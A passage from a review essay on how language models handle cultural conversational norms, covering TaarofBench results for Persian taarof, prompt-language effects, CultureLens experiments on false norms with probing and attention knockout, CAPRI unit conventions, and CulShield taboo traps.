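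Responding to compliments was also hard for the models. In one scene, the model plays a footballer who has just scored the winning goal, and an opponent praises his performance. Llama 3 thanked the opponent and added that its team deserved to win. The expected reply plays down the compliment. But telling a beaten opponent that your team deserved to win would be tactless in many countries, so the scene does not test taarof alone.

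The answer key for compliments may also be too strict. It is based on published descriptions of Iranian manners and requires the speaker to play down praise every time. Replies to praise changed a great deal in Xi'an within 17 years, and they may have changed in Tehran too. The native speakers' results on compliments could help settle this, but the paper reports their results only for the whole set.

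Some models scored higher on particular topics, but the differences could easily be chance. DeepSeek V3 scored 64% on scenes about paying but did badly on requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 61% on scenes about who should sit or go first, compared with 47% for Dorna. With 12 topics, the average topic has only about 26 scenes that call for taarof, so each of these figures has a standard error of roughly 10 points.

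### Polite replies that break the norm

Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an open-source program from Intel that sorts text into four classes of politeness. It rated 84.5% of them "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. Between about 43% and 58% of the replies were therefore rated polite but did not meet Persian expectations, depending on how many of the fitting replies were also rated polite.

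In one example, a co-worker offered to share his lunch. Llama 3 thanked him, said it would love to try some and asked what he had. Polite Guard rated this reply as polite, and it would be charming in many countries, but it fails in the Iranian scene because it accepts too soon. A program given only the words can't determine which country the speakers are in, how well they know each other or whether this is the first offer.

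A developer using such a program to check a chatbot for Iranian users would get a reassuring score for a model that was wrong more than half the time. The program might do more harm in training, because it would reward the model for warm acceptances. The comparison covers only one small model, but the program would ignore the situation when scoring any model's replies.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

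To study gender, the researchers made 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether one of the characters was a man or a woman. All of them called for taarof, and the expected reply was the same for both. All five models did better when the user was a woman. The difference was statistically significant for two of them:

| Model | User is a woman | User is a man |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 30.9% |
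| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.4% | 32.7% |

The models' explanations suggest why. In one scene, two friends are having dinner in a restaurant with their families. The model's character takes out a credit card, and the user, a woman, offers to pay instead. GPT-4o insisted on paying because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". Insisting is the expected reply, but taarof requires it regardless of gender. GPT-4o also assumed that its character was male, though the prompt had not specified a gender.

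Chivalry can therefore be mistaken for taarof. The scores with male users, about a third for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are probably a better measure of the models' knowledge of the custom. Some non-Iranian participants reasoned in the same way, and one wrote that a gentleman would not allow a woman to pay for him. Iranian behaviour may also explain some of the difference. Gohari Sadr and colleagues cite research suggesting that Iranians use more taarof with women, but they think a gap of 12 to 14 points is too large for this to be the whole explanation.

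### The same scenes in Persian

The models did much better when the researchers translated the scenes into Persian. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% where taarof was expected. GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25, Llama 3 gained 13 and Dorna gained 11. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that they did not use in English, even when the prompt placed the scene in Iran.

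This makes sense if the models learned taarof mainly from Persian text and so used it mainly when they wrote in Persian. The translation can also add information, because Persian has familiar and respectful forms of "you", while English has one word for both. In the published example, an assistant professor addresses a senior professor with the respectful form, which gives the model an extra clue about rank.

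Part of the gain could come from models refusing more often in Persian, which would raise their scores on the scenes that call for taarof even if they judged the situation no better. The paper's discussion of the gain concentrates on those scenes. The paper also reports no separate check of GPT-4's judgements of Persian replies.

DeepSeek V3's score in Persian is still 13 points below the 81.8% that native speakers scored on the English version. Native speakers might do better in Persian, so the real gap could be larger.

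Dorna's result is surprising because its makers had trained it further on Persian text. It gained the least from the translation and ended at about 52%, slightly behind the Llama model it came from. Training on more Persian text is apparently not enough if little of it shows people making and refusing offers.

### Does the prompt's language change a model's culture?

The Persian results relate to a wider dispute about whether a model takes on a different culture when it switches language. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, asked GPT the same questions in English and Chinese, then repeated the test with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both models emphasized the group and context more in Chinese, and the individual and formal logic more in English.

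MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes tasks in which models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and judged whether somebody's behaviour came from their personality or their situation. The models also advised an insurance company on two slogans. GPT preferred the one that promised peace of mind about "your future" when asked in English, but leaned towards the one about "your family's future" when asked in Chinese. Telling the models in English to "assume the role of a Chinese person" also moved their answers towards the Chinese pattern.

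Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argue that these differences depend on which models and questions are used. They tested eight models, including versions of GPT and ERNIE, with 30 to 60 items in each of four main experiments, whereas many of the original tasks had only 4 to 12. They found no consistent effect of language. GPT's answers differed between English and Chinese in two of the four experiments and ERNIE's in one, and no model's answers differed on the logic puzzles.

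This replication has problems too. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang had to write new ones. They also asked the models to justify every answer, which may have changed the answers. In the experiment about explaining behaviour, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. If the original study is right, this instruction alone moves English answers towards the Chinese pattern, so it could have hidden much of the difference they were looking for. The replication is good evidence that the effect doesn't appear in every model and task, but weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

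Later work also suggests that the effect of prompt language varies by model. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to agree to an arranged marriage. The prompts were in English or the user's own language, with or without a sentence naming the user's country. When the country was named, switching from English to the user's language moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points towards family and community on a five-point scale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points towards individual choice. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.4. These shifts are tiny, and the two model judges that scored the advice agreed only moderately (correlation 0.575).

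For all three models, naming the country appeared to have a stronger effect than changing the language. The larger models in TaarofBench showed the opposite pattern, responding strongly to Persian but not to "in Iran". The three models here are newer, but the difference may also come from the task. A model that gives advice can draw on training text about Indian families in any language. Refusing a cup of tea gracefully requires the phrases people use, and Persian text probably contains many more examples of these than English text.

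The dispute over Chinese and English doesn't cast much doubt on the Persian gains, because in most of its experiments a model rates a statement or chooses an answer, whereas in TaarofBench it writes the next line of a conversation. A gain of 32 points over about 315 scenes is far too large to be due to chance. It shows that Persian prompts brought out Persian conversational habits in the 2024 models, but not that those models took on Iranian values.

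Language is also an imprecise cue when several countries share it. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate how people in 90 societies would rate 150 situations, such as laughing or flirting in various places. They compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as those in the survey.

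Using the local language helped modestly in the 16 societies where the researchers tried it, removing between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model. But people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the four models reproduced that difference in English or Arabic. Persian may be an unusually good cue because most of its speakers live in Iran. Spanish or Arabic would be a much weaker cue to where the conversation takes place.

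Eriksson and colleagues also asked models for ratings without naming a society. In three of four cases, the ratings were closest to the models' own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth those estimates came second. The match with Americans' actual survey answers was less distinctive. Although these are ratings rather than replies, they suggest that recent models still have a default that they associate with the United States.

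### One reply, and mostly machine-written scenes

TaarofBench scores only one reply per scene, although an exchange of offers and refusals usually takes several. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tried to cover different points in an exchange. In 44% of the scenes the model has to begin the taarof, for example by hesitating before a request. In 26% it has to recognise a ritual phrase and answer it, and in 31% it has to return the user's courtesy, such as by insisting on paying. But a model that refuses the first offer of coffee passes even if it would keep refusing forever, so the test can't distinguish it from one that would accept at the right time.

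GPT-4 wrote two-thirds of the scenes, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Some scenes also contain odd details. In one published example, a professor in Iran invites students to a Thanksgiving dinner, and in another, a sentence about the speaker's zero-carb diet appears in a conversation about borrowing a guitar. Native speakers reviewed the scenes, but a model could reasonably treat Thanksgiving as a sign that American manners apply.

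*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises TaarofBench for covering only one kind of interaction. This is a fair objection to using the benchmark as a general measure of how well a model knows Iran. But the narrow scope is useful for studying conversational norms, because 450 scenes on one custom can show a pattern that a few questions on each of many customs would miss.

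The age of the tested models is a bigger problem. There seems to be no published retest on models from 2026, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still relies on the original scores. Current models may do much better in English, since the larger models of 2024 already gave a fitting reply in Persian about two times in three, or they may still need a Persian prompt to reply fittingly. The scenes are public, so anyone with access to current models could test this.

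### Later tests, in Persian and beyond

*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) includes taarof among 81 Iranian customs and superstitions. It uses a selection test for seven small models. In one part, the model has to say whether somebody in a short scene followed Persian tradition. For instance, an elderly aunt enters the room, and the younger people either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats. Six of the seven models were better at approving the correct behaviour than at rejecting the violation.

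The test includes Llama 3.1 and Dorna2, a version with further training on Persian text. Llama 3.1 approved 63% of the correct behaviours and 27% of the violations, a difference of 36 points. Dorna2 approved 91% of the correct behaviours and 70% of the violations, a difference of 21 points. The Persian training made the model more likely to approve both kinds of behaviour and less able to distinguish them. This is consistent with Dorna's poor results in TaarofBench, though taarof is a small part of the newer test.

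Sakhaeirad and colleagues wrote the questions from their own experience of life in Iran and did not check them with a larger group of Iranians. They also describe taarof as more regular than research on real conversations supports, with a guest always refusing twice and accepting the third offer. A model that followed this pattern exactly would sometimes refuse when an Iranian would accept.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) suggests that writing in Persian doesn't solve every problem. Persian speakers can use a plural pronoun for one person to show respect, and then break the usual rules of agreement to show closeness as well. The study found that GPT-4 could produce the respectful form but not the form that conveyed both respect and closeness.

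There is not yet a close equivalent of TaarofBench for other cultures. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a Japanese task in which the model completes a refusal, and the wrong answers include refusals that are grammatical but too direct. Because the possible answers are supplied, the task is closer to a selection test than to role-play, and its questions come from the author's reading of standard reference works. *JuICE* (2026) collects open-ended writing by models about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, but the models write stories, ideas and advice rather than replies to an offer.

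In *PragAlign* (2026), native speakers of Chinese and Japanese ranked the replies. If TaarofBench used such rankings, it would not need a single expected behaviour for each scene. It could also give credit when Iranians' responses differ from the answer key, as they do about one time in five.

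## Experiments that separate knowing a norm from acting on it

When a model playing an Iranian employee accepts the boss's coffee too soon, it may never have learned that the employee should refuse first, or it may have learned this and not used it. The reply alone doesn't show which. The Persian role-plays suggest the second explanation for the larger models of 2024, which wrote fitting replies far more often when the scenes were in Persian. Other researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by testing whether a model can recognise the right behaviour and, in a separate test of the same norm, whether it can produce it.

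Arif and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, using CultureLens, their set of 9,261 scenarios based on the Cultural Atlas. They also measured what happens inside each model as it answers.

### One birthday present, eight prompts

In the scenario about the wrapped birthday present, the model has to say what the host should do with the gift. The prompt may add that the party is in Indonesia. It may also state the norm, either correctly (people there don't open gifts immediately) or incorrectly (they do). For 3,495 of the scenarios, the prompt can also state a relevant value. In a Thai example about giving feedback on a colleague's flawed project plan, the value is that it is important to avoid harming or offending others.

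Different combinations of this information make eight prompts, and the model answers each one in two ways. In the selection version, it picks one of two actions, such as opening the gift right away or setting it aside. In the free-writing version, it gives advice in its own words, and two model judges decide whether the advice fits the true norm fully, partly or not at all. The judges don't know what the prompt told the model. Because the model always acts as an adviser, neither version tests whether it could play the host gracefully.

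The three models were Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024, and the newer Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of correct choices and the second is the percentage of written answers that fitted the norm:

| What the prompt adds | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 / 44 | 78 / 40 | 76 / 52 |
| Country | 76 / 58 | 84 / 63 | 87 / 75 |
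| Value | 82 / 64 | 94 / 61 | 93 / 75 |
| True norm | 86 / 76 | 98 / 77 | 95 / 82 |
| Country and value | 85 / 76 | 94 / 78 | 96 / 89 |
| Country and true norm | 93 / 93 | 98 / 93 | 98 / 96 |
| Country, value and true norm | 95 / 93 | 99 / 92 | 100 / 98 |
| Country and false norm | 36 / 18 | 29 / 16 | 44 / 43 |

Given only the country's name, the models chose correctly 76% to 87% of the time but wrote fitting advice only 58% to 75% of the time. Arif and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the right behaviour without producing it, and that selection tests therefore overstate how well they would do in open conversation.

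### How much of the gap is unused knowledge?

The second conclusion is sound, but the gap is weaker evidence that the models know norms they don't use. With two options, a model that guesses is right about as often as it is wrong. Llama chose wrongly in 24% of the scenarios, so it may have been right by luck in about another 24%. It chose correctly but wrote advice that didn't fully fit in 27%, and luck could account for most of these. The same calculation, which Arif and colleagues don't make, gives 16% lucky choices against 26% mismatches for Gemma, and 13% against 17% for Qwen. The models weren't guessing blindly, but their scores without a country show that general good manners can also lead to the right choice.

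The two judges were also stricter than the three people who labelled a sample of the written answers. The judges accepted about 49% of the sample, while the people accepted 59%. More lenient scoring would narrow the gap further.

The answers that partly fitted are better evidence of unused knowledge. Arif and colleagues read 60 of these from the prompts that named only the country. In 36 of them, the advice was accurate about the country but left out the behaviour in question. For example, when asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, a book and a long walk, but not time with family, which is the norm in the Atlas. When the prompt added a value, Gemma put visiting family first. Across the scenarios with a value, adding it to the prompt that named the country turned 52% to 72% of the partly fitting answers into fitting ones.

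Adding the 2,208 value sentences that had no content word in common with the norm still raised the share of fitting answers by 7 to 11 points, which suggests that the value sentences did not simply give the answers away. The models seem to have learned more about these countries than their first answers showed, and the value indicated which part was relevant. A model can also work out the right behaviour from a value and general good sense, so some of the gain may not come from knowledge of the country.

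*CultureForest* (2026) also found that models often stay neutral when they write freely about a cultural situation. In most cases, they broke a norm outright in fewer than 1% of answers. In CultureLens, even Qwen gave advice that didn't fit at all in at least 7% of the scenarios where it was given only the country. The two studies use different norms and judges, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but both found many answers that are inoffensive but miss the point.

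An answer that scores as fitting may also be stricter than local people are. According to *Whose Norms?*, models hold to symbolic norms about gifts more firmly than people do. Some Indonesian hosts, for example, would surely open the present despite such a norm.

### What the models assume without a country

When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' written advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced this advantage to between 7 and 9 points.

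This is stronger evidence of a default than the earlier findings that models score higher on Western norms, because those scores could have come from the Atlas describing English-speaking countries more accurately. That can't be the whole explanation here, since naming the country removed most of the advantage. The remaining 7 to 9 points could still come from the Atlas's uneven accuracy, or from the models knowing less about the other countries.

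A selection test would have missed much of this. When the prompt named no country, Llama scored 8 points higher on English-speaking countries than on others in the selection version, and Qwen scored 11 points higher, while Gemma scored about a point lower. Showing a model both options apparently helps it pick a behaviour that it wouldn't have suggested itself.

Arif and colleagues also read 45 answers that didn't fit, all for scenarios from outside the English-speaking group and all written when the prompt named no country. All but one recommended something specific. The advice included using first names, filling a silence in a meeting, giving every opinion equal weight regardless of age, and treating a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional. These are the manners of an office in London or Chicago, which are more specific than general politeness.

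### When the prompt states a false norm

If a prompt names Indonesia and says that people there open gifts immediately, the model can follow that statement or rely on what it has learned about Indonesia. The models usually followed the statement. The share of fitting written answers fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, lower for each model than when the prompt gave no information. In the selection version, all three scored below chance.

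When a prompt about second helpings named only the country, Sweden, Llama answered that it is polite to decline if you don't want more. When the prompt included the false norm, Llama answered that declining is impolite there, "especially when offered by a host". The models seldom expressed doubt. Llama restated the false norm as fact in 75% of its answers, Gemma in 85% and Qwen in 58%. Llama also sometimes made up reasons. For example, it wrote that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because it is considered unclean, a reason the prompt had not given.

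Not all of these answers are mistakes in the ordinary sense. A user who says that people open gifts at once may be describing her own family, and a good adviser would believe her. Qwen often treated the false norm as a condition of the exercise. Of 15 sampled Qwen answers that followed the false norm, 12 attributed it to the prompt, and five of those 12 also gave the usual custom. A reader of those five would learn the true norm, but the scoring counts them the same as Llama's confident error about Sweden.

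Arif and colleagues then kept the false norm's wording the same and changed how the prompt introduced it. They did this with 400 scenarios for Llama and Gemma and 200 for Qwen. The figures are percentages of written answers that still fitted the true norm:

| How the prompt presents the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
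| As a plain statement | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Before the country instead of after it | 38.8 | 43.5 | 80.5 |
| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |
| No norm stated, only the country | 58.8 | 68.0 | about 75 |

Qwen went along with the norm much less often than the other models when the prompt simply stated it, but almost every time when the prompt credited it to a guide. This matters for systems that look up cultural information and add it to the prompt, because that information usually comes with a source. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), for example, supplies explicit norms to a model without retraining it, and in one case this leads the model to add advice about suitable clothing to an answer about sunscreen. Such a system could work well with accurate norms, but these results suggest that the model would not reliably reject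 inaccurate ones.

Some of the resistance in the 91% result may come from Qwen using the user's doubt as a hint, since it scored only about 75% when it had the country and no norm. The false norm in this test is always the opposite of the true one, so a norm that the user doubts reveals both the topic and the likely answer. If Qwen is using this hint, the user's doubt influences it in much the same way as the guide's authority does, but in the opposite direction.

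Naming the country didn't help the models catch the false norm. Llama gave the documented advice in 28% of cases when the prompt stated the false norm without a country, and in 18% when it also named the country. Gemma's share fell from 26% to 17%, and Qwen's hardly changed. Naming the country also made the models more likely to accept true norms. After reading that most people point with their chin, Gemma called the question a trick and said that people typically point with a finger. When the prompt added that the scene was in Samoa, Gemma accepted the norm. For countries outside the English-speaking group, the models followed a true norm that went against their default 61% to 67% of the time without the country, and 88% to 92% with it. Models may well disbelieve a user who describes a custom from home without naming the country.

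### The state of the model before it answers

To find out why the false norms were so persuasive, Arif and colleagues measured the models' internal activity. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers (32 in Llama, 48 in Gemma and 64 in Qwen). Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a state, for every token. The state at the last token of the prompt is especially useful because it comes just before the answer begins.

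They first measured how far this state moves when the prompt names a country:

shift = ‖state with the country − state without it‖ ÷ ‖state without it‖

The double bars stand for the length of the list, treated as an arrow in space. A shift of 0.4 means the state moved by two-fifths of its original length. Of the 75 countries, the United States produced the smallest shift in all three models. Its shift was about half the average for countries outside the English-speaking group in Llama and Gemma, and about three-quarters of that average in Qwen. So when the scene named no country, the models were already close to their state for an American scene. They were often close to their states for the other English-speaking countries too, though New Zealand had only the 31st-smallest shift in Gemma.

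Naming a country increased fitting answers more for countries whose names moved the model's internal state further. The correlation across countries was 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. This agrees with the default in the written advice, but it doesn't show that the position of the internal state causes the default. The shift for the United States could instead be small because text about the country is so common that its name may add little new information to a prompt.

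### Reading the outcome with a probe

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict something from a language model's internal state. Arif and colleagues used a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. They trained it on some of the scenarios to predict, from the state just before the answer, whether the model would follow the false norm. They then tested it on other scenarios.

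The probe's AUROC was 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen answer that resisted the false norm a higher score than a randomly chosen answer that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some prompts could be easier to resist because of their wording, so the researchers also trained a probe on the words alone, which scored 0.65 to 0.68. To check whether the main probe was only detecting which norms the model knew, they tested it on scenarios where the model had written fitting advice when given only the country. Its scores hardly changed. Most of the information was already present after the model had read the false norm without a country, and adding the country raised the scores by only 0.05 to 0.07. The outcome seems to depend mostly on how the model processes the sentence stating the false norm.

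A probe can show that a state contains information, but not that the model uses it. In another experiment, the researchers found a single internal feature in Qwen that predicted resistance with an AUROC of at least 0.83. If this feature controlled the answer, switching it on should have made Qwen resist much more often, but resistance rose only from 46.2% to 49.5%, which could be chance. Switching it off changed nothing, so the feature predicted resistance but did not appear to control it.

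### Blocking the false norm

To test what causes an answer, researchers have to change something inside the model. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it processes each new token. In an attention knockout, researchers stop it from drawing on chosen words. Here, Arif and colleagues left the false norm in the prompt but prevented the model from attending to it while writing the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that fitted the true norm:

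| What the model could use | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Country and false norm | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| The same, with the norm blocked in a few middle layers | 47.0 | 59.0 |
| The same, with the norm blocked in all layers | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| Country only, with no norm in the prompt | 58.8 | 68.0 |

Blocking the false norm restored most of the right answers in scenarios where the models had written fitting advice when given only the country. Llama's rate of resisting the false norm rose from 26% to 89%, and Gemma's rose from 18% to 86%. Blocking helped much less in scenarios where the models had not written fitting advice from the country alone.

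Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so the researchers replaced the states at the false norm's tokens with the average state from the rest of the scene. The share of fitting answers rose from 47% to 76.5%.

Arif and colleagues correctly conclude that the false norm overrides the model's knowledge without removing it. The recovery is less surprising than it sounds, because reading a prompt doesn't change what a model learned in training, and a model that can't use a sentence should behave much as if the sentence weren't there. The location of the effect is more informative. Blocking the norm only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama had 73% of the full effect, and blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 of Gemma had 86%. Blocking it in an equally wide band of later layers did almost nothing, as did blocking an equally long piece of the scene. The models therefore take in the norm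 at a particular stage. They take in true norms at the same stage, with little sign of checking either kind against what they know.

From the middle layers onwards, all three models combined a false norm with the country's name in a measurably different way from a true norm, so they do register some conflict. This difference barely predicted whether Llama and Gemma would resist the false norm (AUROC 0.58 for both), but it was a moderately good predictor for Qwen (0.73), which resisted most. Larger models may make more use of such conflicts, but three models from three developers are too few to establish a trend. Fine-tuning the models on examples that correct a false norm also strengthened their resistance considerably.

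These measurements explain why a model gives up a correct answer, but not why it fails when nobody has misled it. When models were told only the country, between a quarter and two-fifths of their written answers missed the norm, probably in many cases because the models didn't know it. Eriksson and colleagues found that even GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often misjudged which societies are more tolerant of a given behaviour, and underestimated how much societies differ.

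The CultureLens prompts are all in English, which may also have hidden some of what the models know. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared questions in English and local languages across 13 places and roughly 80 models. After allowing for the models' weaker command of some languages, it found that the local language nearly always gave better access to local knowledge.

### Knowing where a user is from

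CultureLens usually gives the model the relevant country. In a real conversation, the model may have to infer the country from a name or a phone number and then use that information. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Yisong Miao, Jian Zhu and Vered Shwartz) tests this with units of measurement, using a set of conversations called CAPRI.

In one conversation from CAPRI, a customer sends a picture of a thermometer and asks for help with it. He gives his name as Antoine and a phone number in the French format. After some talk about the thermometer's two scales, he asks what the temperature is. A helpful answer would be in Celsius, or in Fahrenheit in the American version of the conversation, where his name is James. CAPRI covers temperature, distance, speed, room size and price for users from ten countries.

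Miao and colleagues asked each model to identify where the user in a conversation was from and, separately, to answer the user's question. The best model from each developer identified the country about 80% of the time after a single cue, such as a name, and almost always after two. At first, these models used the right unit 30% to 60% of the time, which they could achieve by guessing. This improved much more slowly with added cues, even though the prompt told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. The cues were clear enough, since people who had lived in the relevant country used a local unit 91% of the time.

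Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely solved the problem. The best ones then chose the right unit about as often as they identified the country. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had almost no gap between the two rates, while the small Qwen and Gemma models still had a sizeable one. General reasoning without this instruction helped less. CAPRI is a clearer case of unused knowledge than CultureLens because the models had both facts they needed and failed to connect them.

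The conversations also suggest that a model's defaults can be American on some topics and not on others. When a conversation had no cues and the researchers asked where the user was from, most models said they didn't know, and those that named a country most often chose the United States. The models also gave prices in dollars, but they gave temperatures and distances in metric units, which Americans mostly don't use. Perhaps each default follows whatever is most common in text on that topic.

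### How far units resemble etiquette

To choose a unit of measurement or answer an offer of tea, a model has to notice that the answer depends on culture, work out which culture is relevant and apply the right convention. CAPRI shows that a model can identify the relevant culture and still fail to apply its convention. This failure probably isn't limited to units of measurement.

But the last step is much easier for units than for ritual refusals. Miao and colleagues chose units partly because each country sets its own officially, which gives a clear right answer. A French user wants Celsius no matter who gives the temperature or how many times they have been asked. For a ritual refusal, the model needs to know the country, who is offering, how often they have already offered and whether the guest is really hungry. An assistant can also avoid choosing between units by giving both Celsius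 and Fahrenheit, but a guest can't both accept and refuse an offer.

The relevant country may also differ from the user's own. A temperature should be in the units its reader uses, wherever they are, but a French visitor in Tehran who asks how to answer an offer needs to know what the Iranian host expects. A model that adapted to the user's own background would give the wrong advice.

For these reasons, reasoning in steps may help less with etiquette than it did with units. Singh and colleagues' retest of NormAd gives some support for this, since asking GPT-5.6 Luna for a short explanation barely improved its judgements when the prompt gave only the country. The CAPRI result would probably carry over best to questions that one fact about a country can answer, such as whether to open a present in front of the guest.

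### Taboos that models recognise and still break

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar two-part test to taboos. Its dataset, CulShield, covers 2,021 taboos in 77 countries and territories. One is giving a green hat to a man in China, where it implies that his wife is unfaithful. A knowledge question asks directly whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. A trap question includes the taboo in an innocent request, and might ask for a friendly note to go with the hat.

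The twelve models and variants, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave unsafe answers to 64% to 92% of the traps, depending on the model and language. In 48% to 76% of cases, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 8B, the two models studied more closely, recognised the taboo in a direct question but broke it in the trap.

GPT-4o mini answered 76% of the English knowledge questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%, yet the analysis counts it as recognising about 95% of the taboos. There are more than three knowledge questions for each taboo, so the rule for counting one as recognised must be lenient. Recognition by this measure also made no practical difference to the model's answers, which were unsafe for 71% of the taboos it recognised and 73% of the few it didn't. Either its knowledge had no influence on its answers, or the measure captures very little knowledge.

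CulShield and CultureLens both found that a good score on direct questions does not reliably predict what a model will write, but they differ on where models are weakest. CultureLens found that models wrote better advice for English-speaking countries, while CulShield found that several models gave unsafe answers more often when the culture in question was close to that of the language used. A plausible reason for the CulShield result is that the mention of a distant country prompts more caution than a taboo from a nearby culture does. A trap question also requires the model to raise a problem that the user hasn't mentioned, which is a different skill from answering a question about manners.

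Reasoning helped less with taboos than with units. When Qwen3 8B reasoned before answering in English, its share of unsafe answers fell only from 76% to 69%. The prompt didn't instruct it to think about culture, so its reasoning was most like the general reasoning in CAPRI, which helped less than specific instructions did.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* found a related gap in questions with local answers. An early version from 2025 compares how likely a model is to answer correctly when asked in English with the cultural context stated and when asked in the local language without it. The 2026 version reports that stating the context improved results by more than 10% for most models. A user who writes in Turkish gives a strong clue about where they live, but many models still need the prompt to state the context. Stating it also made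 the models' answers less varied, which could be a drawback in places where people's habits differ.

### Is judging always easier than speaking?

These gaps may have little to do with culture. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested how well 14 models judge and produce language, using tasks that don't depend on cultural norms. In one task, the model either completes a German sentence with the more suitable of two words, such as "the" or "a", or judges whether a finished sentence is appropriate. Qwen3 14B was 56 points more accurate at judging language than at producing it, and many of the other smaller models were also better at judging.

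The strongest models showed the opposite pattern on this task. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed every sentence correctly but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. The gap between recognising and producing therefore varies between language models, so the results of CultureLens, whose largest model has 27 billion parameters, and CulShield, where the closest analysis covers two small models, may not hold for stronger models. Nobody has yet run either test on the leading models of December 2026.

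Judging can also be easier because of how researchers set up a task. Sieker and Zarrieß included questions that rest on a false assumption, like asking the age of the present king of France. The models had to detect the false assumption themselves when answering, but when they judged someone else's answer, the prompt pointed it out and they only had to decide whether the answer had accepted it. CultureLens has a milder version of this imbalance, since its selection prompt shows the right action next to the wrong one.

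Models can also write well when they choose their own words. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025), people and three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote feedback in English on performances of varying quality, such as a presentation. Evaluators preferred the models' feedback to the human feedback in 66% of comparisons. Even so, the models hedged and kept their distance in situations where people would have been warm, and Zhao and Hawkins warn that users could take this for coldness. Readers may like a reply that differs from what a person would have said. In the Iranian scenes, accepting a first offer was wrong even if the reply was charming.

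## Simulated conversations of several turns

At the Libyan lunch described earlier, each of Amal's answers made sense only because of the ones before it. A test that scores a single reply, as TaarofBench does, can't cover an exchange like that.

In a simulated conversation, a second language model plays the other person and answers whatever the tested model writes. For example, if the second model plays a boss offering coffee, it can repeat the offer only if the tested model refuses, and the tested model then has to choose how to respond. Researchers could instead write the earlier turns themselves and have the tested model write only the last line, but it would then be continuing refusals that somebody else had chosen, and the test wouldn't show whether it would have reached that point by itself.

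The disadvantage is that the score also depends on the simulated speaker and the judge. A simulated boss who never insists would spoil the test, and the judge, usually another model, has to assess a whole conversation instead of a single line.

### A contract that depends on unstated norms

Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, used Gemini 3.7 Flash to write 1,264 scenarios for such conversations: 114 set in China, 216 in France, 359 in Japan, 333 in New Zealand and 242 in Saudi Arabia. The scenarios are based on norms from CultureForest, which takes them from the Cultural Atlas, and CultureBank, which gathers descriptions of customs from social media.

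In each scenario, the tested model, or "learner", tries to get something from another character, who grants it only if the learner follows certain unstated norms. Gemma 4 31B plays the character and is instructed not to explain, hint at or correct etiquette. If the learner breaks a norm, the character can only turn cold, change the subject or refuse.

One scenario takes place in a meeting room in a converted packing shed outside Hastings, New Zealand. The learner, an orchard manager, wants a long-term freight and storage contract from Stacey Wilson, a 41-year-old logistics director. Stacey's instructions contain three norms: New Zealanders may seem casual in meetings but are direct about what they expect; negotiators should appeal to common sense and be clear about their intentions; and nobody should try to change the terms once both sides have agreed. The paper specifies the scenario but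 gives no transcript, so the details of the conversation below are invented to fit the specification.

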